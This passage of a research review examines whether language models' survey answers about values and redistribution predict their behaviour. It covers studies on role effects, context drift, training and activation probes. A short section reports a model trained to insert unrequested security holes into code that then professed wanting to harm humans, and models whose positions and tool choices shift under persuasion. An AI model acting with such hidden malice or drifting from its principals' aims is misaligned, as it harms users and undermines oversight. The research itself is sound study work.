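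For individual models, the correlation between the replies and the longer questionnaire ranged from −0.08 to 0.72. Each correlation is based on rankings of only ten values and has a standard error of about 0.33, so the range is weak evidence that some models are more consistent than others. In all eight models, however, power ranked higher in the replies than in the questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower.

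The answers to the questionnaire were also much more consistent within each value than the replies were. The value an item measured explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers to the longer questionnaire, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the replies, it explained 4%, about what would be expected by chance. A model that endorsed one statement about benevolence usually endorsed the others, but its probability of giving one benevolent reply did not predict its probability of giving another.

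### Recognizing what an item measures

Song and his coauthors suspected that models could tell what the questionnaires were measuring. A personality item about having "a forgiving nature" plainly concerns agreeableness, but a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend does not. To test this, they showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the results from 0 to 1, with high scores for finding most of the correct matches without many false ones. The models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires but 0.09 on the pairs of questions and replies.

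They then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality test, the traits then accounted for 24% of the variation, down from 49%, and the share fell in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance. Recognition therefore seems to explain much of the consistency in models' personality answers, but the evidence for values is weaker.

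The income item is as transparent as any of these. A model can tell that "Incomes should be made more equal" is about equality, and can answer it in line with other items about equality, without giving equality any weight elsewhere. People also know what such items are about, and their answers are still informative. But this transparency makes consistent answers to ten such items weaker evidence than they look.

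Song and colleagues used the human raters to check whether the questionnaires and the replies measure different things, in which case they would disagree for people too. They worked out which replies went with which values using four-fifths of the raters, then tested the result on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test group. People identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire scores, so the two measures are connected in people.

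Even in people, values accounted for only about 8% of the variation in average ratings of the replies, compared with 2% expected by chance. Much of the drop from 53% to 4% in the models may therefore come from using complicated everyday situations instead of one-sentence items. The human comparison also does not measure conduct, because people rated how well replies matched their thinking rather than writing their own.

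Another limit is that the method needs access to token probabilities. The researchers therefore used open models, and the results may not hold for Claude or the main ChatGPT models. The method also relies on fixed replies that a model might never write. To see how plausible these were, the researchers had each model write ten replies of its own to every question and ranked all fifteen by probability. The most probable of the five fixed replies typically came fourth, so the fixed replies were plausible but usually less likely than some of the model's own.

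A reply's length also affects its probability. If each token has a probability of 0.5, ten extra tokens make a reply about a thousand times less probable, whatever values it expresses. The gap between questionnaires and replies remained when the researchers corrected for length. However, the scores for power and benevolence come from partly different questions, some of which may have more predictable replies than others. Comparing replies to the same question would avoid this problem.

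### Attitude scores and everyday tasks

A questionnaire could describe one model's priorities badly and still tell us which of two models is more sexist. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this with 17 models. They gave the models established tests of sexism, racism and moral concerns, and matched each test with a task that people might actually set:

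- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words linked to gender stereotypes.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities. The researchers checked whether white users got better-off neighbourhoods than Black users with otherwise identical profiles.
- For moral concerns, the models gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance. Another model judged whether the advice upheld a value such as care or respect for authority.

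The tests passed some of the usual checks. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, as theory and studies of people would suggest. Most models were also about as consistent as people when the items were reworded. But reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers, and Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism test.

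But the scores did not predict how the models behaved on the tasks. The correlations were weakly positive or negative, and those for sexism and racism were negative. Models that looked less racist on the test tended to give more unequal housing advice. Within a model family, the larger models often scored lower on racism and gave more unequal advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with phrases such as "warm and generous spirit".

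Jung and colleagues suggest that statements like "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, a developer could lower a model's test score without changing its letters. The tasks may also measure something other than hostility to women, since a writer without any could still reproduce the stereotyped language of thousands of existing letters. Each test had only one matching task. With 16 models in this comparison (one could not follow the task instructions), a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be clearly different from zero. The study is therefore better evidence that the scores predict behavior poorly than that they predict the opposite behavior.

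### Where statements and choices agree

Some studies find much more agreement. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra asked seven models how far they agreed with 56 values, including equality, in 132 combinations of country and topic. In a separate task, the models chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The models' choices matched their statements in 81% to 86% of the 7,392 cases, although the researchers conclude that stated values and actions align poorly.

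The two descriptions differ because the models agreed with most of the values. If a model endorses 80% of values and independently picks the action expressing the value 80% of the time, the two will match in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), even though neither predicts the other. To avoid rewarding such chance matches, Shen and colleagues used a score that counts only how well the tasks agree about the values a model rejects. On this score, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini got 0.56 and GPT-3.5 got 0.18.

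GPT-3.5's choices matched its statements in 81% of cases, but in 1,385 cases it rejected a value and then picked the action that expressed it. Its score implies that when it rejected a value, it chose the action consistent with that rejection only about one time in ten. Most of its agreement came from values it endorsed, where it would also have matched by simply picking the more appealing action.

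Some of the mismatches may not be real. A language model wrote the actions, and people from the relevant countries judged only 88% of a sample to be correct. Other mismatches are debatable. For example, one model disagreed with "social power" at work in India but chose an action that involved delegating tasks and making a team keep to its deadlines. This is ordinary management, and a model could choose it while rejecting domination over others.

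Agreement seems to depend on how closely the second task resembles the first. Shen and her coauthors offered two actions written to differ on one value, so the choice came close to repeating the question. By contrast, nothing in a request for a reference letter refers to sexism. The same explanation fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the largest models usually named their highest-ranked option in open questions, which were still about which outcome to prefer. It also fits Epper and Mitrouchev's study of people, in which the item that best predicted dislike of inequality described almost the same task as the experiment.

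Asking a model to reason first does not necessarily make what it writes match the values it states. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios, in which they stated their values, reasoned about the situation and wrote dialogue for it. The dialogue often failed to match the stated values, even after explicit reasoning. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning. A model may therefore appeal to equality in its written reasoning but give it no weight in its final reply.

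### Dividing goods between people

The most relevant evidence for redistribution comes from tasks in which a model has to divide something. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 ten problems that researchers had earlier put to people. Each problem lists some indivisible items, sometimes with money, and how much each person values each item. The models had to find the fairest division, and each answered every problem 100 times. One problem has three people, three items and 5 units of money:

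| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets item 1, B gets item 2 and the money, and C gets item 3, everyone ends up with 45. But C envies A, whose item is worth 50 to C. Giving the money to C instead removes the envy and leaves A, B and C with 45, 40 and 50. Someone who cares about equal outcomes should choose the first division, and someone who cares about avoiding envy should choose the second.

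Among the human respondents, 55% proposed the equal division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never proposed it. In another problem, which didn't involve money, 33% of people chose the only perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 tries and the other models never did. People didn't consistently favor equality either. Across all ten problems, divisions whose only merit was perfect equality were their most common type of answer but made up just 12% of the total.

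The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna let the models choose from four or five ready-made divisions for each of five problems. GPT-4o picked the equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still almost never picked it.

GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have favoured equality but failed to find the equal division. Their explanations support this, since the models often handed out items one by one to whoever valued them most, and sometimes compared the values wrongly. Even when told to care about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o produced the most equal division only about 17% of the time. Newer models are better at arithmetic and might do better. Whatever its cause, the difference matters for claims about conduct, because a model that picks the most equal of five draft budgets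 may not write an equal budget from scratch.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, on a different question. It cast each model as one of four pirates dividing treasure and, depending on the condition, asked the model whether its share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. The models' answers matched those of people in the same situations 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61% of the time, no more often than some much smaller models.

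The standard of fairness changed with the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, three models usually applied a test in their written reasoning, such as "Did I get at least a quarter of the total value?" or "Does anyone have a share I would prefer?" When asked about swapping, they reasoned mostly about their own gain, unless the division was already free of envy. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, although a substantial fraction of people did.

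Han and colleagues point out that judging a share and deciding on a trade are different problems, so a change of standard need not be inconsistent. But such a change limits what a survey can predict. An item that asks whether a society is fair is like the question about an acceptable share, while an agent negotiating a contract faces a decision more like the swap. The pirates also had a stake in the result, unlike an official who divides other people's money. Hufe and Weishaar's task would be a better test, because in it an uninvolved person redistributes the earnings of two others. As of early October 2026, no results from such a test with current models appear to be public, though a less prominent study may exist.

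### Records of real conversations

Records of real use avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed a week of conversations with Claude from February 2025. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and has access to the data. From a random sample of 700,000 conversations, they kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and list the values its replies stated or implied, with short labels such as "personal agency".

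This produced 3,307 different labels. The most common were helpfulness (23% of the conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. This test is lenient because a reviewer may accept "professionalism" as a fair description of a reply but probably wouldn't have chosen it. Claude may also be inclined to label its own replies as helpful.

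The researchers counted any consideration about what is good or right as a value if it seemed to influence a reply. This definition is much broader than Schwartz's. A reply that helps someone write a polite email could count as expressing professionalism even if Claude would have written a rude one on request.

Users' requests also shape what the records contain. "Healthy boundaries" appeared most often in advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. When Claude supported a value that the user had expressed, it expressed the same value in 20% of cases. If Claude helped both supporters and opponents of redistribution write speeches, the records would show it expressing equality for the supporters and economic freedom for the opponents, but not which value Claude itself prioritizes.

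Cases in which Claude resisted the user are more informative, because a value conflicted with the request. Claude resisted strongly in 3% of the conversations, and it expressed the user's value in only 1.2% of those. It was more likely to state ethical principles openly, such as preventing harm. But these conversations mostly involved requests that probably broke Anthropic's rules, such as help with hacking, so they reveal little about contested political questions. Few users probably asked for anything that would force Claude to choose between equality and growth.

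Anthropic's later study, *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), deals with part of this problem. It covers 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. The researchers grouped the earlier labels into 339 values, looked for values that tended to occur together, and found four main dimensions, including warmth versus rigour and deference versus caution. When they compared models and languages, they adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed.

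Differences remained after these adjustments. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Opus 4.7 was the most cautious model, at 0.24 standard deviations above the average, and Sonnet 4.6 was the most deferential, at 0.14 below it. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus would be more cautious than one with Sonnet about 61 times in 100. The models therefore differ in how they usually behave, but this difference does little to predict any one conversation. The four dimensions together captured only 15% of the variation in the values expressed.

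The adjustments also remove only the differences that the labels capture. Two users may ask for feedback on a business plan and express the same values, but if one sounds nervous and the other confident, the nervous user may get a warmer reply because of their tone, not because of the language or the model.

A more basic limitation for claims based on surveys is that neither study compares the conversations with the same models' questionnaire answers. The records do suggest that Claude's most consistent priorities in ordinary work concern how to help. Huang and colleagues found that helpfulness, transparency and thoroughness varied least from task to task. None of the four later dimensions is about equality or any other political value, so a survey about redistribution may cover something that plays little part in most of the model's work.

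### A test for redistribution

Suppose one model scores 6 on the income item and another scores 3. If the scores reflect how much weight the models give to equality, the models should differ on tasks like these:

- Dividing a city budget of $100 million among road repairs, business grants, a park and support for poor households. The model that scored 6 should give more to poor households. It should have to write the budget itself, since a menu could make it look more egalitarian than it is.
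- Judging benefits claims. The rules settle most claims, and a model that ignored them would be a bad official whatever its values. Any difference should appear in borderline claims, for example when a form is a day late and the rules allow discretion.
- Summarizing a debate on a wealth tax. The model that scored 6 might give more space to arguments about inequality. But a model that values equality could also believe that summaries should be neutral, so two identical summaries would not show that it lacks the value.

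The tasks should not mention the survey, and the model should do them in separate sessions so that it cannot match its behavior to an earlier answer. To test the effect of tools, the researcher could have the model enter the budget or the decision in a working system instead of describing what it would do.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of models' survey answers about redistribution with their decisions about it. Hosseini and Khanna had models divide goods but did not compare the results with survey answers. Jung and her coauthors compared models' scores with their behavior on tasks, but not for redistribution. Shen and her coauthors included equality among the values they studied, but the models only chose between descriptions of actions. Hall, Imas and Nguyen measured support for redistribution but had not yet connected it to decisions. None of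 the studies of stated values in this section gave a model tools that could move money or decide a claim, so there is least evidence about the conduct that would affect people most directly.

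## Changing the role, the conversation or the training

A model's answers to a questionnaire or its decision on a benefits claim can depend on the role a user gives it, the text it has already read and any further training by its developer. Researchers have varied all three to see how they affect the values a model expresses. A role or a long document changes only the context, so its effect should end with that context, whereas further training changes the weights and can affect every later conversation.

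### How a role could change an answer

Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out an account of role effects that compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, an idea that others had discussed since at least 2022. On this account, a model comes to answer in a particular character in three steps:

1. To predict the next words of novels, speeches and forum arguments, a model has to learn how many kinds of people talk and act. Early training therefore produces a model that can continue a text as any of a vast number of characters.
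2. Later training favours one character, the Assistant. Each approved reply serves as evidence about who is speaking, so training raises the weight of characters who would give that reply and lowers the weight of those who would not.
3. Training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, not one fixed character. The text in the context shifts the weights among them again, and can bring out a different version or another character altogether.

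Suppose training leaves a weight of 80% on an egalitarian Assistant, which answers 6 to the income item, and 20% on a market-minded one, which answers 3. The average answer is 5.4. If the conversation so far is four times as likely with the market-minded version, the new weights are proportional to 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4. The two versions now have equal weight, so the average falls to 4.5, although the network hasn't changed. The overwork experiment may have worked the same way, with rejected summaries raising the weight on a frustrated worker.

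The best evidence for the account comes from training on narrow tasks. When researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code, it also began to say in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm humans. This did not happen when the prompts in the training data asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, but writing it unasked suggests malice rather than obedience to a request. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

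Some behaviour fits this account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then yes, which is not how a knowledgeable character would talk. Marks and colleagues reply that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and did it badly. They may be right, but they could say the same of almost any behaviour that no plausible character would show, which makes the account hard to refute.

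In a coin-flip test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who would set a harmless dice problem if a coin came up heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before the later training, the model was close to even across many such messages. The model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, so a preference associated with the Assistant seems to have affected text outside that character. The later training may have given the network some preference of its own, or it may only have taught the network to expect conversations with harmless tasks.

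Under the persona selection model, the Assistant may be inconsistent across contexts, so accepting that theory does not settle whether the Assistant has stable values. But it does affect which evidence is relevant. A gradual change in the Assistant's own answers over a long conversation is evidence about the Assistant, unlike the opinions a language model gives when assigned the role of a landlord. The user may not notice such a change.

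### Whether an assigned role carries over to other tasks

In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) gave models a questionnaire about moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. The models answered with no role, as a liberal, as a conservative, and as people with detailed demographic profiles. The role significantly changed most of the scores. The answers without a role resembled those the models gave as conservatives, although models usually score left of centre on political questionnaires.

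The models matched real people less closely when answering as conservatives than when answering as liberals. Because their impression of a conservative was poor, its resemblance to their answers without a role is weak evidence that they hold conservative values. The researchers also found that the answers without a role did not lean consistently towards those of real liberals or real conservatives.

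A role that changes a model's survey answers may not have the same effect on its other writing. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) assigned five open models characters defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. The political characters were left or right on economics and libertarian or authoritarian on social questions. Each model answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted about everyday subjects such as work, family and music. The researchers scored the surveys with the standard scoring keys and had GPT-4o judge which traits the other texts expressed.

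They measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 if every text expresses the same trait and 1 if the texts are evenly divided:

entropy = −Σ P(x) · log P(x) / log(number of possible traits)

P(x) is the share of texts that express trait x. With two possible traits, a split of 92 to 8 gives an entropy of about 0.40. Political characters averaged entropies between 0.36 and 0.70 on political traits, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 0.26 for happy and sad characters on happiness. Models were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts. In the chats, they expressed assigned traits no more consistently than unassigned ones.

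A researcher who has confirmed a political role with a survey therefore cannot assume that the role will show in conversation. But the low consistency in chats is not evidence that the characters changed sides, because Reusens and colleagues counted neutral replies as inconsistent, and their own reading of the chats suggests that politics often didn't come up. Someone on the economic left can describe her favourite music without mentioning taxes, for example. It would be fairer to ask the same character to draft a budget or advise a voter, since politics is harder to avoid in those tasks.

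### What reading and discussion change

Context can change a model's answers even when nobody assigns the model a role. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models support or oppose positions on 51 political questions, including gun control and abortion, before and after reading up to 80,000 words of political writing. Half of the material leaned conservative and half progressive.

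Grok-4 changed 27.2% of its answers, or about 14 out of 51. The other models changed between 6.7% and 18.4%. Answers generally moved towards the politics of the text. Conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models started with mostly progressive answers and had more room to move in a conservative direction. When the models searched for material themselves, they changed at most 10.8% of their answers, perhaps because the research software kept short excerpts and summaries instead of long texts.

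The main results do not show how many answers would have changed if the model had read 80,000 words about cookery instead, or if the researchers had asked again without giving it anything to read. Some of Grok-4's 27.2% may be the kind of variation that small wording changes and random sampling produce. The movement towards each text's politics is better evidence than the total number of changes that the reading affected the answers.

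Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. Grok-4's choices changed in 23.3% of cases, about as often as its answers did, though not necessarily on the same topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0% of its answers and 25.6% of its choices, so monitoring only its answers would have missed much of the change.

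Some of these changes could have been reasonable responses to new facts. To test this, the researchers removed the sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to the survey topic. On a smaller set of texts and topics, reading conservative texts changed 90% of Grok-4's answers, both with the full texts and with the 200 closest sentences removed. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information.

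Their results support only part of that conclusion. The 50 closest sentences alone also changed 90% of Grok-4's answers, so the relevant passages and the rest of the text each seem to have been enough without the other. The rest may also contain good arguments. For example, a chapter on why societies should distrust rapid reform is relevant to gun control even if it never mentions guns, and a measure of similar meaning could easily miss it.

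Direct argument had larger effects on some models. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions. When the other model tried to persuade it with facts, the figure rose to 72.7%. The researchers picked safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, so the rate might be lower on less disputed questions. They also measured the changes immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how long the changes would last if the conversation moved on.

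### Opinions in communities of agents

When agents work together, each agent's messages become part of the others' context. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated more than 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents. In the simulations on political questions, each agent had a profile based on a real person and formed an opinion on a statement, such as one about mandatory vaccination. The agents then exchanged messages for eight rounds, and software sorted the messages each agent received into those from friendly contacts and those from unfriendly ones.

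Communities usually began with weak opinions and ended with stronger ones, often agreeing with the statements. Majorities shifted from left to right more often than from right to left. The researchers suggest that discussion can amplify biases in the underlying models, but the shift could have other explanations. If 80 communities start with a left-wing majority and 20 with a right-wing one, and a tenth of each group switches, eight will move right and two left, even though neither side is more persuasive. A growing tendency to agree would also look like a drift to the right if more of the statements expressed right-wing views.

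El and colleagues described the changes with a formula borrowed from the physics of magnets. In its simplest form, the probability that an agent agrees in the next round is:

P(agree) = logistic[β · (friends' opinions − opponents' opinions) + g]

Each opinion counts as +1 or −1, β is the strength of social influence, and g is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers estimate from its profile and the question. These terms separate the agent's starting disposition from the effect of its circumstances, as the prior-environment-cognition model does for survey answers. A version with only g predicted political opinions no better than chance for three of the four main models. A fuller version, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly contacts, was right 75% to 86% of the time.

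Those scores give switches as much weight as the far more common rounds in which an agent kept its opinion. In most settings, the largest group of agents never switched. The results therefore show that an agent's messages help predict when it will change its mind, not that most agents adopt whatever they hear. The main experiments used small models, but the fuller formula also worked well for a mixed community of GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

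### How training forms and changes values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' stances through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated how likely each reply was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers then measured how far the average probability of each stance moved:

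drift = probability at the end of a training stage − probability at the start

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example replies. It changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. When the smallest Llama model was trained on real chatbot conversations, its probability of a neutral reply on immigration rose by 0.38, and almost all of that rise came in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on artificial instructions and answers, neutrality barely changed and support for immigration rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach a position on immigration, so a model can acquire a political stance without its developer choosing one.

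The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favour replies that raters preferred over replies they rejected. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely changes the stances from the earlier stage, though some of the changes they measured were not that small. With the same data, one of three methods raised support on climate change by 0.27 and another by only 0.01. The usual effect was modest because the preferred and rejected replies mostly expressed similar stances. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two clearly differed, preference optimization did change the models' stances.

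Bhatia and colleagues use "value" for an average stance on one topic, which is closer to what Schwartz calls an attitude. A rise in a model's support for immigration does not show that it now gives more weight to equality. The experiments on insecure code are better evidence about general dispositions, and they suggest that these too can change after training on an apparently unrelated task.

A new version of a product may involve different data, methods and starting weights, so a survey of the old version provides little evidence about the new one until someone repeats it. In French, for example, GPT-5.2's answers on economics were far to the left of GPT-3.5's. Even if both models had stable values, a claim about what "ChatGPT" believes about economics would have been wrong for one of them.

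### Reading a value inside the model

Researchers can also look for values in a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. A probe is a simple formula that predicts some property from these numbers:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, and the researchers fit the list w and the number b to examples. The list w defines a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the score. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) applied probes to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which are components that pass information between parts of a text. The best probe distinguished liberal from conservative with 90% accuracy, although picking the best of about a thousand heads inflates that figure somewhat.

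A model needs information about political leaning to understand a conservative politician's speech or to write for either side of a debate. A historian can recognize a fascist pamphlet without being a fascist. A probe may detect only this kind of knowledge, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model is committed to either view.

An intervention tests whether the direction affects what the model writes. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, the researchers altered the output of 256 attention heads while the model answered the Political Compass in English. Its answers moved towards whichever side they chose, under all 11 phrasings of the prompt. The direction therefore has a causal effect on answers, which a probe alone could not show. But pushing a model towards "conservative" may do much the same as telling it to play a conservative. The experiment shows that the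 researchers can produce either set of answers, but not which set, if any, reflects a priority the model has without the intervention.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, come closer to separating knowledge from preference. They distinguish between a model representing an ice cream as cold, which describes it, and as good, which evaluates it. They had two open models choose between pairs of tasks, calculated how strongly each model preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict those preferences from the model's activations. The predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured preferences at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

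They then told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones for the ordinary Assistant, but 1.15 points higher for the evil character. Another probe was trained on a separate model that only encodes the content of a text. It still scored harmful tasks lower, though by a smaller margin, so subject matter alone does not seem to explain the reversal. The original probe appears to track how favourably the current character regards a task.

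Changing the activations also changed the choices. When the researchers pushed one task up this direction and the other down, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% at one extreme to 99% at the other. Pushes of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The direction found with the Assistant also controlled the choices of six other characters, and pushing the evil character along it made its replies more evil.

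The researchers altered a supposed attribute and saw the answers change, which is the kind of causal evidence that Borsboom and his coauthors ask for. The result suggests that different characters partly share a way of representing what they favour, though they favour different things. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference common to all the characters and found no clear sign of one. So the experiment supports the idea that models have something like preferences, but counts against attributing one fixed set of them to the weights. The experiment concerned choices between tasks, so to make a similar case about equality, a researcher would have to find a direction that predicts how a model divides money, then show that weakening it makes the divisions less equal without making the model less capable in general.

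### Different answers from the same rule

A model whose answers change with its role and the text it has read may still have stable values. A lawyer may argue for a wealth tax for one client and against it for another while voting the same way for forty years. Her arguments follow from a steady view about what lawyers owe their clients, and they are poor evidence about how she would vote. A model could similarly follow one rule that gives different answers in different roles.

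But this defence can be too easy to make, because some rule always connects contexts with answers. A model's weights determine its probabilities in every context, even if the model just repeats whatever it last read. For the rule to count as a value, a researcher should be able to state it before the test, and it should depend on things that matter to the decision, such as who is worse off and whose interests the model has a duty to represent.

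Suppose a model proposes how to divide a $10 million relief fund between a poor district and a rich one of the same size. One hypothesis is that it follows a rule: favour the poor district when free to decide, and argue for the client when representing someone. The rival hypothesis is that it copies the politics people associate with its assigned background. With invented but plausible amounts, the two hypotheses predict these proposals for the poor district:

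| Role | Stable rule | Copied politics |
|---|---|---|
| Former union organizer, free to decide | $8 million | $8 million |
| Former banker, free to decide | $8 million | $5 million |
| Former union organizer, representing the rich district | $3 million | $8 million |

Testing only the union organizer with a free choice would not show which hypothesis is right. Replacing her with a banker changes the stereotype but not the duty, so a model that follows the rule should still propose $8 million. Making the organizer represent the rich district changes the duty, so the same model should propose $5 million less. Despite this difference, its answers would support the claim that it has a stable priority.

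The same task could show whether reading changes the model's priorities or only gives it information. The model could read a long conservative history that contains nothing about the two districts or how relief funds work, then decide freely. A drop in the poor district's allocation from $8 million to $5 million would count against the rule. If the model instead read a report showing that the poor district had already received $20 million from another fund, the same drop would be consistent with the rule.

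## Tests of moral competence

A model that passed the relief-fund test would have a stable priority, but not necessarily moral competence, which requires judgements based on the considerations that matter. For example, the model could have learned to favour whichever district a text describes as poor, even when that district has no use for the money.

It is largely true that morally competent people disagree about redistribution, that the same answer can rest on good reasons, bad reasons or none, and that there is no agreed answer key. These are the premises of an argument that opinions on redistribution cannot measure moral competence at all, but they support a slightly weaker conclusion.

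### What an opinion on redistribution can show

Competent people disagree about redistribution, both about facts, such as how much taxes discourage work, and about how to weigh need against what people have earned. An answer can still be evidence of competence if competent people give it more often than incompetent people do. Suppose 50% of competent respondents and 40% of incompetent ones would answer 6. If we started out thinking a respondent was equally likely to be either, a 6 would raise the probability of competence from 50% to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40), or about 56%. That is very weak evidence, and to estimate those percentages we would need some other way to tell the two groups apart.

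The point about reasons applies to any test that records only answers. A pupil who writes that 17 × 24 is 408 may have copied it, but the answer is still good evidence of skill because few faulty methods produce it. On the income item, careful reasoning, a memorized table and a habit of agreeing can all easily produce a 6, so a 6 is weaker evidence of moral competence.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluate models' ethical competence and found that most compare models' answers with a supposed "ground truth". They object that reasonable people hold different moral views, so there is no definitive answer key. One reply is that some answers are still clearly wrong. If a model fully agrees that a rich country should let people starve when it could feed them at almost no cost, we have reason to doubt its competence.

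This reply is right, but it helps much more to detect incompetence than to establish competence. Suppose 1% of competent respondents and 5% of incompetent ones would agree with the statement about starvation. Starting again from even odds, agreement would lower the probability of competence to about 17%, while disagreement would raise it only to 51%. The item "Incomes should be made more equal" doesn't even help detect incompetence, since someone who gives it a 1 may still want to guarantee everyone food and shelter. Opinions can therefore reveal some moral failures, but a researcher has to examine how a model responds to reasons to establish that it is competent.

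### Tests that psychologists designed for people

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. Lawrence Kohlberg described moral development as a series of stages, from avoiding punishment to following general principles of justice. Georg Lind used these stages to build the Moral Competence Test, which *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* applied to a language model. The test presents two dilemmas, one about a doctor and one about workers who break the law. Each comes with 12 arguments, six for what the doctor or workers did and six against, and respondents rate how acceptable each argument is.

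The score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that comes from the quality of the arguments, as measured by Kohlberg's stages. Someone who gives +3 to every good argument and −3 to every bad one, on both sides, scores 100, while someone who gives +3 to every argument for her own side and −3 to every argument against it scores 0. Supporters and opponents of the doctor's decision can therefore get the same score. A similar test about redistribution would check whether a model that answers 6 rates a good argument against equalizing incomes highly.

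The Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed in the 1970s, also uses Kohlberg's stages. People read a dilemma, rate 12 considerations and rank the four most important. They score higher for choosing considerations based on moral principles. Some of the 12 sound impressive but mean nothing, to catch people who choose whatever sounds sophisticated. Tanmay, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) gave the test to early models in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*. GPT-3 scored about as well as random answering, and GPT-4 about as well as a typical graduate student.

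These scores are mainly of historical interest because the models are long outdated. Discussions of Kohlberg's stages and of the tests have also been in print for decades, so a model may recognize a high-stage argument just as models recognize which trait a questionnaire item measures. Not everyone accepts that the later stages are better. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that newer tests use different definitions of moral competence and lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

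### Performance, competence and three problems

In February 2026, Haas, May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* that existing tests measure moral performance rather than moral competence. May's university describes their argument in UAB Reporter (2026). Recent studies have found that many people prefer a model's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist, and some researchers have concluded that models have moral expertise. May replies that plausible advice is not enough to show such expertise.

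Haas and her coauthors identify three problems in testing moral competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model can imitate moral reasoning without the competence that normally underlies it. Training data includes the standard moral puzzles and commentary on them, so a good answer may repeat someone else's. Fluent language also inclines readers to see a mind behind it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds.

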